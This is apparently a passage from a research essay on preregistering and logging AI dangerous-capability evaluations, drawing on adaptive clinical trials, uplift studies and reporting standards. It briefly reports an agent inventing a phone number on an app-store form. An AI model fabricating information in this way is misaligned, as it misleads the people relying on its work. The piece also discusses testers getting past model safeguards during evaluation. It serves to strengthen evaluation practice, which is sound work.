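AISI's researchers share positive and negative results with one another in a common format, mainly so that colleagues don't repeat failed experiments. The same records would help an outside reviewer tell a technique that failed from one that nobody tried. For example, a report that fine-tuning made no difference is much better evidence than a report that never mentions fine-tuning.

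The checklist also gives advice on prompts and scaffolds. Researchers should find and fix egregious failures, make sure the model uses its tools properly and exhaust the prompting techniques that might help. AISI leaves the more intuitive parts of the work as "evolving norms", which a working group coordinates. That is sensible for work that relies on judgment, but the instruction to exhaust prompting techniques is hard to enforce because the published summary gives no number of hours and no equivalent of METR's top-five rule. A team could comply after either two days or two months of work.

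AISI preregisters its elicitation protocols but not its final prompts, which fits this approach well. Its checklist keeps researchers from leaving out a baseline or tuning on the test tasks. It would do more to prevent a weak test if each plan also stated how much elicitation work the team would do.

### Trials in which people prompt freely

Researchers have already run preregistered human uplift trials that fix the time but let participants choose their prompts as they work. The researchers give some participants an AI model and others only ordinary tools, then compare how well the two groups do.

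A good example is the trial that Hong, Kleinman and colleagues (2026) ran for the research group Active Site, reported in *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology*. It tested whether language models would help novices with the laboratory work involved in building a virus from its genetic sequence. The researchers randomly assigned 153 people with little or no laboratory experience to use either the internet alone or the internet plus models from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI, without the usual safety classifiers. Everyone first received four hours of training in using language models.

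The participants then had 39 four-hour sessions over eight weeks in the summer of 2025. They worked alone on five tasks, with no protocols and no help from staff, and could make as many attempts as they liked. Those with models could switch between them and ask anything. The researchers had preregistered the trial and its main outcome, whether a participant completed the three core tasks.

Four of the 77 participants with models succeeded on the core tasks (5.2%), compared with five of the 76 without (6.6%). The models may have helped participants grow human cells, where 68.8% succeeded with them and 55.3% without, a difference just short of statistical significance. Participants with models also got further through the steps of each task on average. But so few people completed the core tasks that the trial had only about a 36% chance of detecting a doubling of the odds of success.

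Registering the outcome in advance affected which result the trial emphasized. Among participants who attended nearly all the sessions, 79.7% of those with models succeeded at growing cells, against 62.5% of those without, a significant difference. A team free to choose its headline result afterwards could have led with this one. Hong and colleagues reported it as a secondary result, below the null result on the outcome they had registered.

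Uplift can be much larger for work done on a computer. In *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks* (2026), access to language models raised novices' accuracy from about 5% to over 17%.

Hong and colleagues had to change their plan several times. So few people passed the opening test of handling small volumes of liquid that on the second day the team introduced an easier standard for moving on. After the sessions had ended, the team also lowered the threshold for success at producing a virus to a fifth of the original one, which was unrealistic with the materials it had supplied. The researchers analysing the data did not yet know who had used the models, so they could not choose a threshold that favoured one group, which would normally be the concern with such a late change. They also registered their detailed statistical analysis after the trial had started but before they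 learned the group assignments.

A test of a single model has no second group to hide, so testers can't use quite the same protection. The nearest equivalent is a test set that nobody has run yet. The team can revise its rules while working on the development tasks because it doesn't yet know how the changes will affect the final score.

The trial also allowed the models to change. While it was under way, participants gained access to OpenAI's GPT-5 on August 7 and Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.1 on August 18. Vaccaro's template would have required exact versions. For a study of what novices could do with the best available tools, fixing the companies rather than the versions was probably the better choice, although it makes the result harder to attribute to any one model. *RCTs for Human-AI Evaluation* (Paskov, Wei and colleagues, 2026), based on interviews with 16 practitioners about problems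 in uplift trials, lists versioned evaluation infrastructure among the emerging solutions.

Equal time did not produce equal elicitation. Some participants hardly used the models, while others used as many as 1.4 million tokens, and 40% never uploaded an image. Yet heavier users were not clearly more successful at growing cells. Hong and colleagues warn that their results may not be a good estimate of the worst case, because people who were better at prompting might have got more out of the same models. That is acceptable in a test of what novices would manage, but if the aim is to find out what a model can do in capable hands, a plan that sets 400 hours of work also has to specify who will do it.

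Vaccaro, Song and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating Human-AI Safety*, call preregistration "essential" for uplift trials. They want researchers to specify in advance the conditions that could increase harm, such as participants' training, the scaffold, the amount of computation and any fine-tuning. They also propose that government AI institutes run a secure registry, where independent experts would review each plan before data collection and only approved people could read it. Capability testers could use the same registry to prove that they had committed to a plan without making public which dangerous tasks they intended to run.

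### A sample plan for a cyber test

Nobody has run the plan below, and its figures are examples rather than recommendations. A developer wants to know whether a new model could break into small company networks without human help. Each task would take a skilled professional about eight hours, at a cost of $800. METR's rule therefore gives a minimum budget of $1,600 per attempt, and the plan uses that figure as its cap. One pass through the 20 development tasks costs up to $32,000, and the development budget covers 15 passes.

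| Field | Illustrative commitment |
|---|---|
| Question | Can the model, working alone, solve at least 20% of the test tasks? |
| Tasks | 60 simulated break-ins, split at random into 20 development tasks and 40 test tasks before anyone runs the model on them |
| Team | 4 testers, each with at least 3 years of experience in both security work and building AI agents |
| Effort | 400 to 600 staff hours and up to $480,000 of computation. The team may not report a negative result if it stops before 400 hours. |
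| Permitted methods | Any prompt, scaffold or publicly available tool, and up to 3 fine-tuning runs on development tasks, with the developer's safeguards off |
| Budget per attempt | $1,600 of computation |
| Stopping rule | After 400 hours, the team stops once it has addressed the 5 most common causes of failure and has gone 100 hours without solving another development task. It stops in any case at 600 hours, or when only the $192,000 for choosing the final setup remains, and reports whether the score was still rising. |
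| Final setup | The 3 best setups each get 2 new attempts at all 20 development tasks, and the one that solves the most goes forward. If they tie, the one with more successful attempts wins. |
| Freeze | The team files a digital fingerprint of the prompts, code and model at least 24 hours before the first test run. |
| Test runs | 5 attempts at each of the 40 tasks, for 200 attempts and up to $320,000. A task counts as solved if at least 1 attempt succeeds. |
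| Spurious failures | The team fixes crashes, missing files and refusals, then reruns the attempt up to 3 times. If the fault persists, it reports the task separately and does not count it as a failure. |
| Cheating | An attempt fails if the model gets the answer from outside the simulated network. The report gives 2 scores, one under this rule and one that counts such attempts as successes. |
| Decision | If the model solves 8 or more of the 40 tasks under the main rule, the developer treats it as over the capability threshold. |
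| Outside review | A reviewer reads 50 failed attempts chosen at random. If the reviewer rejects the team's explanation for more than 5, the team must re-examine every failure. |
| Changes to the plan | The team records each change and its reason within 24 hours. |
| Report | Within 30 days, the team reports the baseline score, the development score after every 100 hours and both test scores. All 4 testers state whether they know of an easy way to improve the result. |

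## How adaptive clinical trials plan for change

The sample plan for a cyber test lets the team change its prompts and tools as it learns, within limits it sets before starting. Medical researchers have done something similar for decades with adaptive designs, which are trial plans that allow changes during the trial under rules written beforehand. Under these rules, researchers might end the trial early, recruit more people or drop one of several doses, depending on how the patients have fared so far.

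The main guidance in the United States is *Adaptive Designs for Clinical Trials of Drugs and Biologics* (2019), from the Food and Drug Administration (FDA), the agency that decides which medicines companies can sell. The FDA expects a company to settle, before the trial starts, when it will look at the results, what it may change, the exact rule for each change and how it will analyse the data.

The International Council for Harmonisation (ICH), through which regulators and drug companies agree on shared standards, has also drafted international guidance, *E20 Adaptive Designs for Clinical Trials* (2025). In February 2026, *EU pharmaceutical groups suggest fixes to ICH E20 guideline* (Eglovitch, 2026) reported that drug companies had objected to doing more work to justify an adaptive design than a fixed one. E20 was still a draft that September, according to the conference programme for the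 American Statistical Association's *Navigating ICH E20* (2026). Until ICH agrees on a final version, existing guidance such as the FDA's remains valid.

### Five looks at the same trial

Suppose researchers are comparing a new drug with a placebo. They calculate a p-value, which is the chance that a useless drug would produce a difference at least as large as the one they see. If the p-value is below 5%, they conclude that the drug has an effect. They therefore accept a 5% chance of a false positive when the drug does nothing. (Half of those errors make the drug look helpful and half make it look harmful. The FDA usually counts only the helpful half, so it puts the limit at 2.5%.)

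Now suppose the researchers check the results after each fifth of the patients and stop as soon as the p-value drops below 5%. A useless drug gets five chances to look effective. If the checks were independent, the chance of at least one false positive would be 1 − 0.95⁵, or about 23%. But each check includes all the earlier patients, so the results tend to be similar, and the actual chance is about 14%.

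To see where this comes from, let X₁ to X₅ be the results from each fifth of the patients, measured in standard errors. If the drug does nothing, each X is a random draw from a normal distribution with mean 0 and standard deviation 1. The combined result at look k is

Z_k = (X₁ + … + X_k) / √k

A p-value below 5% means that Z_k is above 1.96 or below −1.96. The chance that this happens at least once in five looks is 14.2%.

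The remedy is to require stronger evidence at each look. In 1977, Pocock proposed using the same stricter limit every time. For five looks, Z_k must be above 2.41 or below −2.41, which corresponds to a p-value of 1.6%. In 1979, O'Brien and Fleming proposed a limit that starts very high and falls as data accumulate. For five looks, the limit at look k is 2.04 × √(5/k), which falls from 4.56 at the first look to 2.04 at the last.

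| Look | Share of patients | Chance of a false positive so far, with a 5% limit each time | Pocock's p-value limit | O'Brien and Fleming's p-value limit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 20% | 5.0% | 1.6% | 0.0005% |
| 2 | 40% | 8.3% | 1.6% | 0.13% |
| 3 | 60% | 10.7% | 1.6% | 0.84% |
| 4 | 80% | 12.6% | 1.6% | 2.3% |
| 5 | 100% | 14.2% | 1.6% | 4.1% |

Both methods bring the overall false-positive rate back to 5%. Pocock's makes it easier to stop early but sets a stricter limit for the final analysis. If a trial runs to completion with a p-value of 3%, the drug fails under Pocock's limit but passes under O'Brien and Fleming's. The FDA estimates that checking the results once, halfway through, with an O'Brien-Fleming limit reduces the average size of a trial by about 15% if the drug works as well as hoped.

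With either method, researchers have to fix the number and timing of the looks in advance. This is awkward, because patients join at unpredictable rates while the people who review the data meet on set dates. In 1983, Lan and DeMets proposed treating the 5% as a budget that the trial spends as it goes along. A formula, chosen beforehand, gives the amount that researchers may have spent by the time they have a fraction t of the data. One common formula is

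α(t) = 2 × [1 − Φ(1.96 / √t)]

where Φ(x) is the chance that a draw from the same normal distribution falls below x. It releases 0.56% by the halfway point, 1.1% by 60% and the full 5% at the end. If researchers plan their first look for the halfway point but don't meet until they have 60% of the data, they use a p-value limit of 1.1% instead of 0.56%. At every later look, they set the limit so that the added chance of a false positive equals the newly released part of the budget.

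This works only if the results don't influence the timing. The FDA warns researchers not to use a result close to the limit as a reason to bring the next look forward.

PARADIGM-HF, a large trial in patients with chronic heart failure, used interim looks of this kind. It compared a new combination drug with an older drug, enalapril, and counted deaths from cardiovascular disease and hospital stays for heart failure. The researchers planned to check the results after a third, a half and two thirds of the expected events, and to stop the trial if the new drug was clearly better. At the third look, the drug's benefit crossed the limit for stopping, and they ended the trial.

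Stopping early also has drawbacks. Researchers learn less about side effects, and they tend to overestimate the benefit because a trial is most likely to stop early when chance has made the drug look especially good. Statisticians can correct for much of this bias if they plan the correction in advance.

### Giving up, dropping arms and adding patients

Researchers can also stop a trial that is unlikely to succeed, which statisticians call stopping for futility. This can make them miss an effective drug, but it can't produce a false positive, because they stop without claiming that the drug works.

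A futility rule may be binding or nonbinding. If it is binding, the researchers must stop whenever the results are poor enough, and in return they can use a slightly easier standard for success. If they carry on anyway, the FDA will probably treat the trial as a failure, whatever the final result. ICH generally recommends nonbinding rules, which researchers can override if, for example, the drug looks unusually safe.

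When a trial has several treatment groups, or arms, researchers can drop the weak ones partway through. STAMPEDE, a prostate cancer trial, compared a single control group on standard hormone treatment with several groups that received that treatment combined with other therapies. The researchers could drop any combination that did poorly at an interim analysis. In a trial of a human papillomavirus vaccine, researchers started with three formulations and chose one to keep testing.

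PREVAIL II, a trial of the Ebola drug ZMapp, had an even more flexible plan. The researchers could check the results after every two patients but could not act on them until each group had at least 12. They could add new drugs during the trial. If a drug worked, they could make it part of the standard care they compared the next drug with.

Researchers may also find partway through that they need more patients. In a trial of Eliprodil for severe head injuries, the researchers were unsure how well patients on the placebo would recover, which affects how many patients a trial needs. They recalculated midway from the combined results, without separating the drug and placebo groups, and raised the target from 400 to 450. A change like this has little or no effect on the false-positive rate, because it doesn't depend on whether the drug seems to be working. If researchers instead recalculate from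 the drug's apparent effect and make no statistical correction, they can more than double the false-positive rate.

For complicated plans, statisticians simulate the whole trial many times with a drug that doesn't work and count how often the drug passes. The FDA says 100,000 simulated trials are enough to estimate this false-positive rate to within about 0.1 percentage points.

### Who sees the interim results

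Under ICH's draft, an independent data monitoring committee reviews the results while the trial is still running. Its members have no other role in the trial and no conflicts of interest, and a separate group of statisticians prepares its reports. The committee applies the rules in the plan and tells the company what to do next, usually without giving any figures. If it recommends ending the trial, it can share enough of the results for the company to decide whether to stop.

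The company, the doctors and the patients don't see the interim results because knowing them could change how they behave. The FDA gives the example of doctors who hear halfway through a trial that a drug looks weak. They may take this as proof that it doesn't work, though the early data are unreliable, and put less effort into keeping patients in the trial. If patients then drop out, the missing data could spoil the final result.

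Even a change to the plan can reveal the results. If a formula sets the new number of patients based on the drug's effect, anyone who knows the formula and the number can work out the effect. ICH suggests allowing only a few possible sizes, so that a wide range of results leads to the same change. The company can also keep the formula in a confidential document and tell hospitals only that recruitment is continuing.

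### Matching the parts to elicitation

Most parts of an adaptive trial have some counterpart in capability testing. The table includes an effort floor, which is the minimum effort a team must make before it can report that it did not find a capability.

| Clinical trial | Capability test | How well it transfers |
|---|---|---|
| Arms with a shared control group | Elicitation methods compared with the same baseline | Well, although methods can work together in a way that arms usually don't |
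| Minimum number of patients before stopping | Effort floor | Very well |
| Stopping for success | Ending elicitation once the model is clearly over the capability threshold | Well, but testers don't learn how far over it is |
| Stopping for futility | Abandoning a method that doesn't seem to help | With care, because small samples hide real gains |
| Adding patients | Scheduling more attempts if many runs break | Well |
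| Data monitoring committee | An outside party who sees interim test scores | Partly, because testers have to see their development results |
| Error spending | A limit on false reassurance from repeated looks at the test results | Only if testers start by assuming that the model is dangerous |

Adding attempts is the simplest case. If a team needs 200 usable attempts and faults in the test environment spoil a quarter of all attempts, it should schedule about 267. As in the Eliprodil trial, the increase doesn't depend on how well the model is doing.

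Abandoning methods needs more care. Suppose a model solves 20% of tasks with its current scaffold, and a new planning step would raise this to 30%. The team tries the step on 20 development tasks and drops it unless the model solves more than four. The team will drop this useful step by chance about 24% of the time. With 60 tasks and the same 20% cut-off, this falls to about 6%.

Elicitation methods also depend on one another. Turtayev and colleagues' best agent did almost as well when they removed any one of three parts, so a team that judged each part separately might have concluded that none of them mattered much. Futility rules for elicitation should therefore be nonbinding, and a team should be free to bring back an abandoned method after changing something else. The PREVAIL II plan comes closest to how Turtayev and colleagues worked, since they kept each successful change in the agent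 before trying to improve it further.

Picking the best method causes the same bias as picking the best arm. According to ICH, the treatment with the largest effect at an interim look will, on average, seem better than it is. Suppose a team tries ten setups on 20 development tasks, and each setup has a true success rate of 40%. If their results are independent, the winner will score about 57% on average. Drug researchers often keep the early patients in the final analysis and correct for the selection, because patients are hard to recruit. Capability testers can more simply ignore the development score and run the winner on the test set.

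The monitoring committee is harder to copy, because testers improve a scaffold by reading failed runs and so have to see the development results. An outside body such as AISI could instead hold the test tasks. At set points it would run the team's latest setup on a fresh batch of tasks and tell the team only whether to continue. The developer's managers would not see the scores, so they couldn't end the work when the model was just short of the threshold. The testers wouldn't see them either, for the reason the FDA gives. A team that hears halfway through that a model looks harmless may stop trying, and its report would then confirm the early impression.

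The outside body would need a separate batch of tasks for each look, and good tasks are expensive. A team told to continue would also learn that the model had not yet clearly passed the threshold. One or two looks would probably be enough.

### Where the comparison fails

Drug regulators worry most about false positives, because patients would then take a drug that doesn't work. A trial's power is its chance of detecting a real effect of the hoped-for size. A trial with 90% power will miss a drug with that effect 10% of the time, and under the FDA's usual 2.5% limit on false positives, it will pass a useless drug at most 2.5% of the time. Under ICH's draft, companies should also check that a trial has adequate power, but the draft sets no comparable limit on false negatives.

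In a dangerous capability test, a false negative is usually the more serious error. An O'Brien-Fleming limit on early successes would make little sense, because if a model breaks into a simulated network on the third day of testing, the number of times the testers looked doesn't change that result. False positives do occur, for instance when a model cheats or was trained on the answers. Testers can catch these by checking the successful runs, but not by requiring a stricter p-value.

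Testers can still use error spending if they reverse the starting assumption, presuming that the model is over the threshold and requiring evidence that it isn't. The sample cyber plan presumes that the model is under the threshold, which it sets at eight out of 40 test tasks, or 20%. A model whose true success rate on such tasks is exactly 20% has a 44% chance of solving seven or fewer, in which case the developer will treat it as under the threshold.

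To reduce that risk to 5% or less, the developer would have to treat any model that solved more than three tasks as over the threshold. If the developer could then run more tasks and check again, it would need a Pocock or O'Brien-Fleming limit, because each check would be another chance of false reassurance. METR's 2024 example protocol requires such a correction when a company repeats an inconclusive test.

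Drug researchers sometimes put safety first in a similar way. The Rotavirus Efficacy and Safety Trial, which the FDA cites as an example, enrolled up to 100,000 infants to test whether a vaccine raised the risk of a serious bowel condition. The researchers planned interim looks at the data, as they would when testing whether a drug works. The trial is a better model for capability testers than PARADIGM-HF because its main question was about harm.

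Even a well-designed safety test accounts only for chance in which tasks the team used and how the model's attempts turned out. Nobody can calculate the same kind of error rate for the search for better prompts. Drug researchers treat the patients in a trial as a sample of the people who might later take the drug, but testers don't sample prompts. They write the tenth prompt because the ninth failed, and all ten may share a flaw that nobody has noticed, such as a missing tool.

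Clinical trials also differ from dangerous capability tests in what they measure. A drug that helped one patient in a thousand would fail its trial, because doctors care about how patients do in general. But one prompt in a thousand that gets a model to complete a cyberattack could be enough for an attacker, who can reuse it and pass it on. Testers therefore look for the best result, and the average over all the prompts they tried is a poor guide to it. What they can conclude from a long run of failures is a separate problem, which depends on when they were allowed to stop.

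Simulations have the same limitation. Although testers can easily simulate how often a model will solve seven or fewer of 40 tasks, they can't use simulation to estimate how likely they are to think of the change their agent needs.

A trial also tests treatments that already exist. ICH expects the plan to name every treatment that researchers might choose. Even in PREVAIL II, where researchers could add new drugs later, each drug was a specific product by the time anyone received it. Capability testers, by contrast, invent their methods during the test, in response to its results. The FDA strongly discourages such unplanned changes in a trial unless the company has discussed them with the agency first.

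Medical guidance makes two exceptions that suit elicitation better. For exploratory trials, which researchers run to find a promising dose or group of patients, ICH says a plan may sometimes give general principles instead of exact rules, because researchers will usually confirm the findings in a separate trial. In elicitation, work on the development set is exploratory, and the run on the test set is the confirmation. The FDA also often accepts changes prompted entirely by information from outside the trial, as long as the people making them haven't seen the interim results. Likewise, if someone publishes a better scaffold after a team has frozen its setup, the team could adopt it, provided nobody has seen the test scores.

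Neither exception makes testers search hard. A drug company already has a reason to, because if it explores carelessly and picks the wrong dose, its confirmatory trial may fail and it may lose the drug. Regulators can therefore concentrate on stopping companies from exaggerating their findings. An AI developer often has an incentive not to search hard, so a capability test plan needs to set a minimum level of effort, and someone outside the company should check that the team met it.

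## The case for open-ended testing with every change recorded

Some researchers think testers should commit to much less in advance than a drug company does before a trial. They see elicitation as exploration, so they want the plan to fix only the question and how the team will interpret the results. Testers would then work as they see fit and record what they do.

In the sample cyber plan, the team would keep the question, the split between development and test tasks, the cheating rule and the threshold of eight tasks out of 40. It would drop the 400-hour minimum, the limit of three fine-tuning runs and the stopping rule. If the testers realised in the third week that their agent needed a better way of keeping notes, they would build one, then record and explain the change. Under Vaccaro's staged option, they would have had to foresee the change.

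The team would keep two records. The first would list every prompt, tool and setting it tried, none of which count as deviations because the plan left them open. The second, a deviation log, would record each departure from what the plan did fix, such as dropping a test task, along with the date, the reason and the likely effect on the result.

Kapoor, Kirgis and colleagues (2026), in *Open-World Evaluations for Measuring Frontier AI Capabilities*, come close to this view. They study long, messy tasks in real settings, such as getting an app into Apple's App Store, where nobody can foresee every obstacle. They let testers step in when an agent meets an obstacle unrelated to the ability under test, as long as the testers record when, why and how they intervened.

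### Agreeing beforehand on what a result will mean

Even in such open-ended work, Kapoor and colleagues want testers to state what they are measuring and which claims a success would support. Their example is a compiler, a program that translates code into a form a computer can run. A team of Claude agents built it for about $20,000 in an experiment at Anthropic. Because they judged it against different standards, enthusiasts saw months of expert engineering done in days, while critics saw a program well short of what a competent engineer would produce.

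Psychologists and medical researchers have a stronger way of settling such questions early, called the registered report. Before collecting data, the researchers send a journal their question, methods and analysis plan, and reviewers can ask for changes. If the journal accepts the plan, it promises to publish the study whatever the outcome, provided the researchers carry it out properly. Once the data are in, reviewers check that the researchers followed the plan and that their conclusions fit the results.

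Scheel, Schijen and Lakens (2021), in *An Excess of Positive Results*, compared 71 registered reports in psychology with 152 ordinary papers. Researchers had found support for their first hypothesis in 96% of the ordinary papers but only 44% of the registered reports.

Part of the gap may come from the choice of studies. Researchers may choose registered reports when they doubt a hypothesis, and 41 of the 71 reports repeated earlier work. But even among the 30 that tested something new, only half supported their hypothesis. A drop from 96% to 50% is hard to explain unless ordinary journals were missing many negative results or researchers were turning negative results into positive ones.

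A similar format might raise the share of positive results in capability testing, where developers would often rather find nothing. An outside body would review the plan before the developer ran the model, and the developer would promise to publish whatever the result. Reviewers could also object to a weak test while the developer could still improve it, which is more useful than objecting after the release.

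Government institutes have endorsed something similar through the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science, which includes nine countries and the European Union. The network's *Best Practice* describes preregistration as best practice for AI tests. By its definition, a team writes, reviews and approves the experiments and draft reports of the results before it starts setting up the model. Drafting the report this early helps because the team must decide what it would write about a low score before it has one to explain.

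### How often researchers record their changes

If the plan leaves most things open, readers depend on the testers' records, and evidence from psychology suggests that such records are often incomplete. In *Comparing dream to reality*, Claesen and colleagues (2021) checked 27 studies that had earned a preregistration badge from the journal *Psychological Science* between 2015 and 2017. Only two had followed their plans completely. Of the other 25, one disclosed every departure, 15 disclosed some and nine disclosed none. Most departures involved the sample size, the rules for excluding data or the statistical analysis.

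These were some of the first preregistered studies in the field, so the researchers may have lacked practice. But in *The potential of preregistration in psychology*, van den Akker and colleagues (2024) examined 300 studies and also found that undisclosed departures were common. Many plans lacked the detail needed to carry out the study. They found no sign that plans had improved over time, though longer templates tended to produce more complete ones.

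If a psychologist changes a preregistered study without disclosing it, readers can catch the change by comparing the paper with the plan. The plan for an open-ended capability test doesn't list the prompts, so it's harder for readers to notice when testers leave out a failed experiment.

Capability testers run their models through software that can log every attempt automatically, whereas a psychologist who tries an analysis and abandons it may leave no record. The network advises testers to keep full logs and label each run as debugging, development or final testing. An outside reviewer with access to the developer's usage records could then check that the report gives the correct number of runs.

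### Filling in a deviation log

Psychologists have responded to the poor record with templates. Willroth and Atherton (2024), in *Best Laid Plans*, based one partly on a survey of 34 journal editors. The table below shows the template's main fields, with an invented example from a capability test.

| Field | What the researcher enters | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Type | The part of the plan that changed | Token budget |
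| Reason | Why it changed, such as an error, new knowledge or a plan that proved impossible | In 14 of 20 failed development runs, the model was still making progress when it ran out of tokens |
| Timing | Whether the researcher had already seen the data or the results | After the development runs and before any test run |
| Original wording | The relevant words of the plan | "2.5 million tokens per attempt" |
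| Description | What the researcher did instead | Allowed 10 million tokens per attempt |
| Reader impact | How the change should affect a reader's view of the result | A failure is now more informative, but readers can't compare the score directly with those of earlier models |

The timing of a change shows what the team could have been reacting to. Raising the token budget after development is ordinary elicitation, but a team that lowered it after seeing a worrying test score would need a very good explanation. Including the original wording saves readers from having to find the plan and work out which sentence the team meant.

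Willroth and Atherton also provide a separate table for steps that the plan never mentioned. In an open-ended capability test, this second table would be much longer than the first.

Lakens (2024), in *When and How to Deviate From a Preregistration*, argues that researchers should sometimes depart from their plans. He gives five kinds of reason, and each has a likely counterpart in capability testing:

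- An unforeseen event, such as a company withdrawing a tool halfway through.
- An error in the plan, such as the wrong file name in Task 79.
- Missing information, such as a plan with no rule for counting refusals.
- An assumption that turns out to be false, such as the belief that 2.5 million tokens would be enough.
- A failure in something the test relied on, such as a command-line tool that never worked.

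Researchers should say when, where and why they departed from the plan, and then judge how the change affected the severity of the test. A test is severe if it would probably expose a false claim. In psychology, trying a second analysis usually makes a test less severe, because a false claim gets another chance to pass.

A developer's claim that its model lacks a dangerous capability becomes more convincing if the model keeps failing as the team changes the prompts, tools and scaffold, because each change gives the model another chance to show the capability. Changing the scoring after a success may make the result less convincing.

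Lakens also asks whether sticking to the plan would have made the conclusion less valid. With Task 79, it clearly would have.

### What STREAM asks developers to report

*STREAM (ChemBio)* (McCaslin, Alaga and colleagues, 2025) is a standard for the reports that AI companies publish about their models. McCaslin and colleagues consulted 23 experts and chose 28 criteria, each worth one point, half a point or nothing. The standard covers benchmark tests of chemical and biological capabilities, though they think it would be fairly easy to extend to areas such as hacking. It grades only the reporting, so a clear report of a poor test can score well.

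To earn half a point on one criterion, a company must say what evidence would have significantly changed its conclusion about the model's risk. For the full point, it must also say whether it registered this in advance, either publicly or with a credible outside body. In the sample text, a fictional developer tells the British and American institutes beforehand that it will raise the model's risk tier if at least three of these five things happen:

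- The model beats the average human expert on two or more benchmarks.
- It raises novices' performance by at least 30 percentage points.
- Testers get past its safeguards at least 40% of the time.
- Internal tests show a major increase in the threat in at least four scenarios.
- More than half of an expert panel thinks the model needs stronger safeguards.

Suppose the model met the first two conditions, and testers got past its safeguards 39% of the time. The developer could leave the tier unchanged, but readers would see how close the result was to the registered limit. Without that limit, the developer could have decided afterwards that 50% was sensible. McCaslin and colleagues let companies change their interpretation later if they learn something new, as long as they disclose the change.

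A company could apparently earn the full point on this criterion by admitting that it hadn't registered its interpretation, because it only has to state whether it did. The admission would still help readers, who could discount the conclusion accordingly, but it wouldn't stop the company from moving the threshold.

A related criterion covers which scores would show that the model has or lacks the capability, and whether the company chose them before the test. In the sample, a score below 60% on a multiple-choice test about laboratory problems counts as strong evidence that the model lacks expert skill, because science undergraduates score 60%. A higher score counts as only minor evidence that the model has the skill, because answering multiple-choice questions is much easier than helping someone in a laboratory.

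This reasoning is sound only if the testers elicited the model's best performance, so readers also need to know how hard they tried.

McCaslin and colleagues ask companies to list their elicitation methods, including the prompts, tools, scaffold and any fine-tuning. They give full credit only for much more detail, such as how the team designed the prompts, what data it used for fine-tuning and how many tokens or how much time the model had. If the safeguards were on, the company should describe how hard it tried to get around them.

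The sample text also counts people's time:

| Work in the sample text | Effort |
|---|---|
| Core elicitation team | 6 full-time researchers for 8 weeks |
| Finding ways around safeguards | 240 person-hours over 6 weeks |
| Extra work on one test with many refusals | 12 person-hours |
| Prompting strategies from outside specialists | 120 person-hours |
| Advice from subject experts | 40 hours |

At 40 hours a week, the core team alone would have worked 1,920 hours. A reader learns far more from these figures than from a statement that the company "used custom prompts and scaffolding", which could also describe an afternoon's work. But the standard doesn't require companies to report the hours they spend on elicitation. It mentions time spent only as one way to describe attempts to get around safeguards, so a company could leave out the most useful numbers in the sample and still get full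 credit.

Companies should also report whether they varied the test conditions and, if so, what happened. In the sample, the fictional model scores 47.3% with standard elicitation and 52.6% with additional scaffolding. It reaches 63.7% when the team also allows more tokens and time and keeps the best of five answers. The last step combines two changes, so a reader can't tell how much of the 11-point gain came from the longer limits and how much from the repeated attempts. A log that recorded each change separately would have shown this.

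A detailed record of how to get a model to help with biological weapons would be dangerous to publish. McCaslin and colleagues let a company withhold such details if it shows them to an independent body, such as a government institute, and that body vouches for them in the report. This should work well for prompts, but a company would rarely have a security reason to hide the number of hours it spent on testing.

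### Keeping a record as the work goes on

Official guidance focuses on recording prompts and settings. The US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) published a draft guide, NIST AI 800-2, in January 2026. According to CAISI's *Towards Best Practices for Automated Benchmark Evaluations*, the guide covers choosing benchmarks, running them and reporting the results, and was open for public comment until the end of March. Smith (2026) reported in *NIST Seeks Public Input on Draft Best Practices* that CAISI wants testers to begin by documenting what they intend to measure and how they will use the results.

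According to Princeton University's *Comment on NIST AI 800-2 Initial Public Draft* (2026), NIST's draft also recommends documenting the test settings and considering whether to publish results for individual questions, and it describes releasing transcripts as an emerging practice. The comment urges NIST to treat transcripts as essential to any serious assessment of an agent's safety, because a final score can hide what the agent did along the way.

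The international network's guidance goes into more detail on elicitation. It followed a preliminary consensus that members reached after a meeting in San Diego in December 2025, described in CAISI's *International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation, and Science Publishes Consensus Areas* (2026). In the guidance, members advise testers to record what they changed at each step, why they changed it and how it affected the results. They also advise testers to list the settings they discarded and record why they chose the final ones.

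The network suggests using two to five tasks for first experiments, 70% to 80% of the tasks for tuning and the remaining 20% to 30% for the final measurement. With the 60 tasks in the sample cyber plan, this would leave only 12 to 18 for the final test instead of 40. The network calls these percentages a rule of thumb, and a team with so few tasks would probably do better to keep more for the final test.

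This guidance doesn't cover tests of agents, which need more choices about tools and scaffolds, or how to interpret results. Both matter a great deal in dangerous capability testing. The advice on records should still be easy enough to apply to agents, as the network says of many of its practices.

The app experiment by Kapoor and colleagues is an example of such a record for an agent. They first did two practice runs to find faults in the setup. In the main run, the agent built a simple breathing-exercise app, completed Apple's forms and submitted it in about 45 minutes, and Apple approved it ten days later. People stepped in five times. The researchers attributed four of these interventions to Apple's rules or infrastructure faults, and one to the agent, which had lost track of where to find its login details.

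One of the four was a crash in the software that ran the agent. Kapoor and colleagues classed it as an infrastructure fault but said this was a judgment call. A sceptic can therefore reclassify the crash and count two failures by the agent instead of one. Readers could not have made that adjustment if Kapoor and colleagues had reported only that the agent "needed almost no help".

The published logs show that the agent made up a phone number for Apple's form. A tester who checked only whether Apple accepted the app would have missed this.

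Full logs can be hard to review because transcripts of long tasks can run to hundreds of millions of tokens. Kapoor and colleagues accept that no review is certain to find everything important. METR had its testers read every run that scored below the maximum, which would be impractical for transcripts this long without AI tools. A short log of the main decisions, backed by the full transcripts, would be much easier to check.

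Few testers publish all the basic settings a reader would need to repeat their tests. *Evaluation Cards* analyzes about 100,000 published test results, mostly from ordinary benchmarks, and reports that 96.5% of the combinations of model, benchmark and measure lacked at least one of these settings. Where a developer and an outside tester had both reported on the same model and benchmark, the outside testers had provided 16.6% of the settings and the developers none.

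The framework behind *Evaluation Cards* comes from a review of 52 papers. It covers the registered plan, changes made during a run, and differences between runs. But the public tool leaves early commitments and mid-run changes to separate preregistration systems, because its creators feared that testers would ignore it if it required information they don't already publish. They may be right, but the tool therefore omits the least visible part of a test, which goes unrecorded unless testers use another system.

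Even a complete log does not make a team work hard at elicitation. Readers could see from the log that the team had spent only two days on it, but they might not see this until after the company had released the model.

### Two changes that push in opposite directions

A log should also state whether each change made the test harder or easier for the model. The same change can strengthen one conclusion and weaken another:

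| | The model succeeds | The model fails |
|---|---|---|
| The change made the test harder | Stronger evidence that it has the capability | Weaker evidence that it lacks the capability |
| The change made the test easier | Weaker evidence that it has the capability | Stronger evidence that it lacks the capability |

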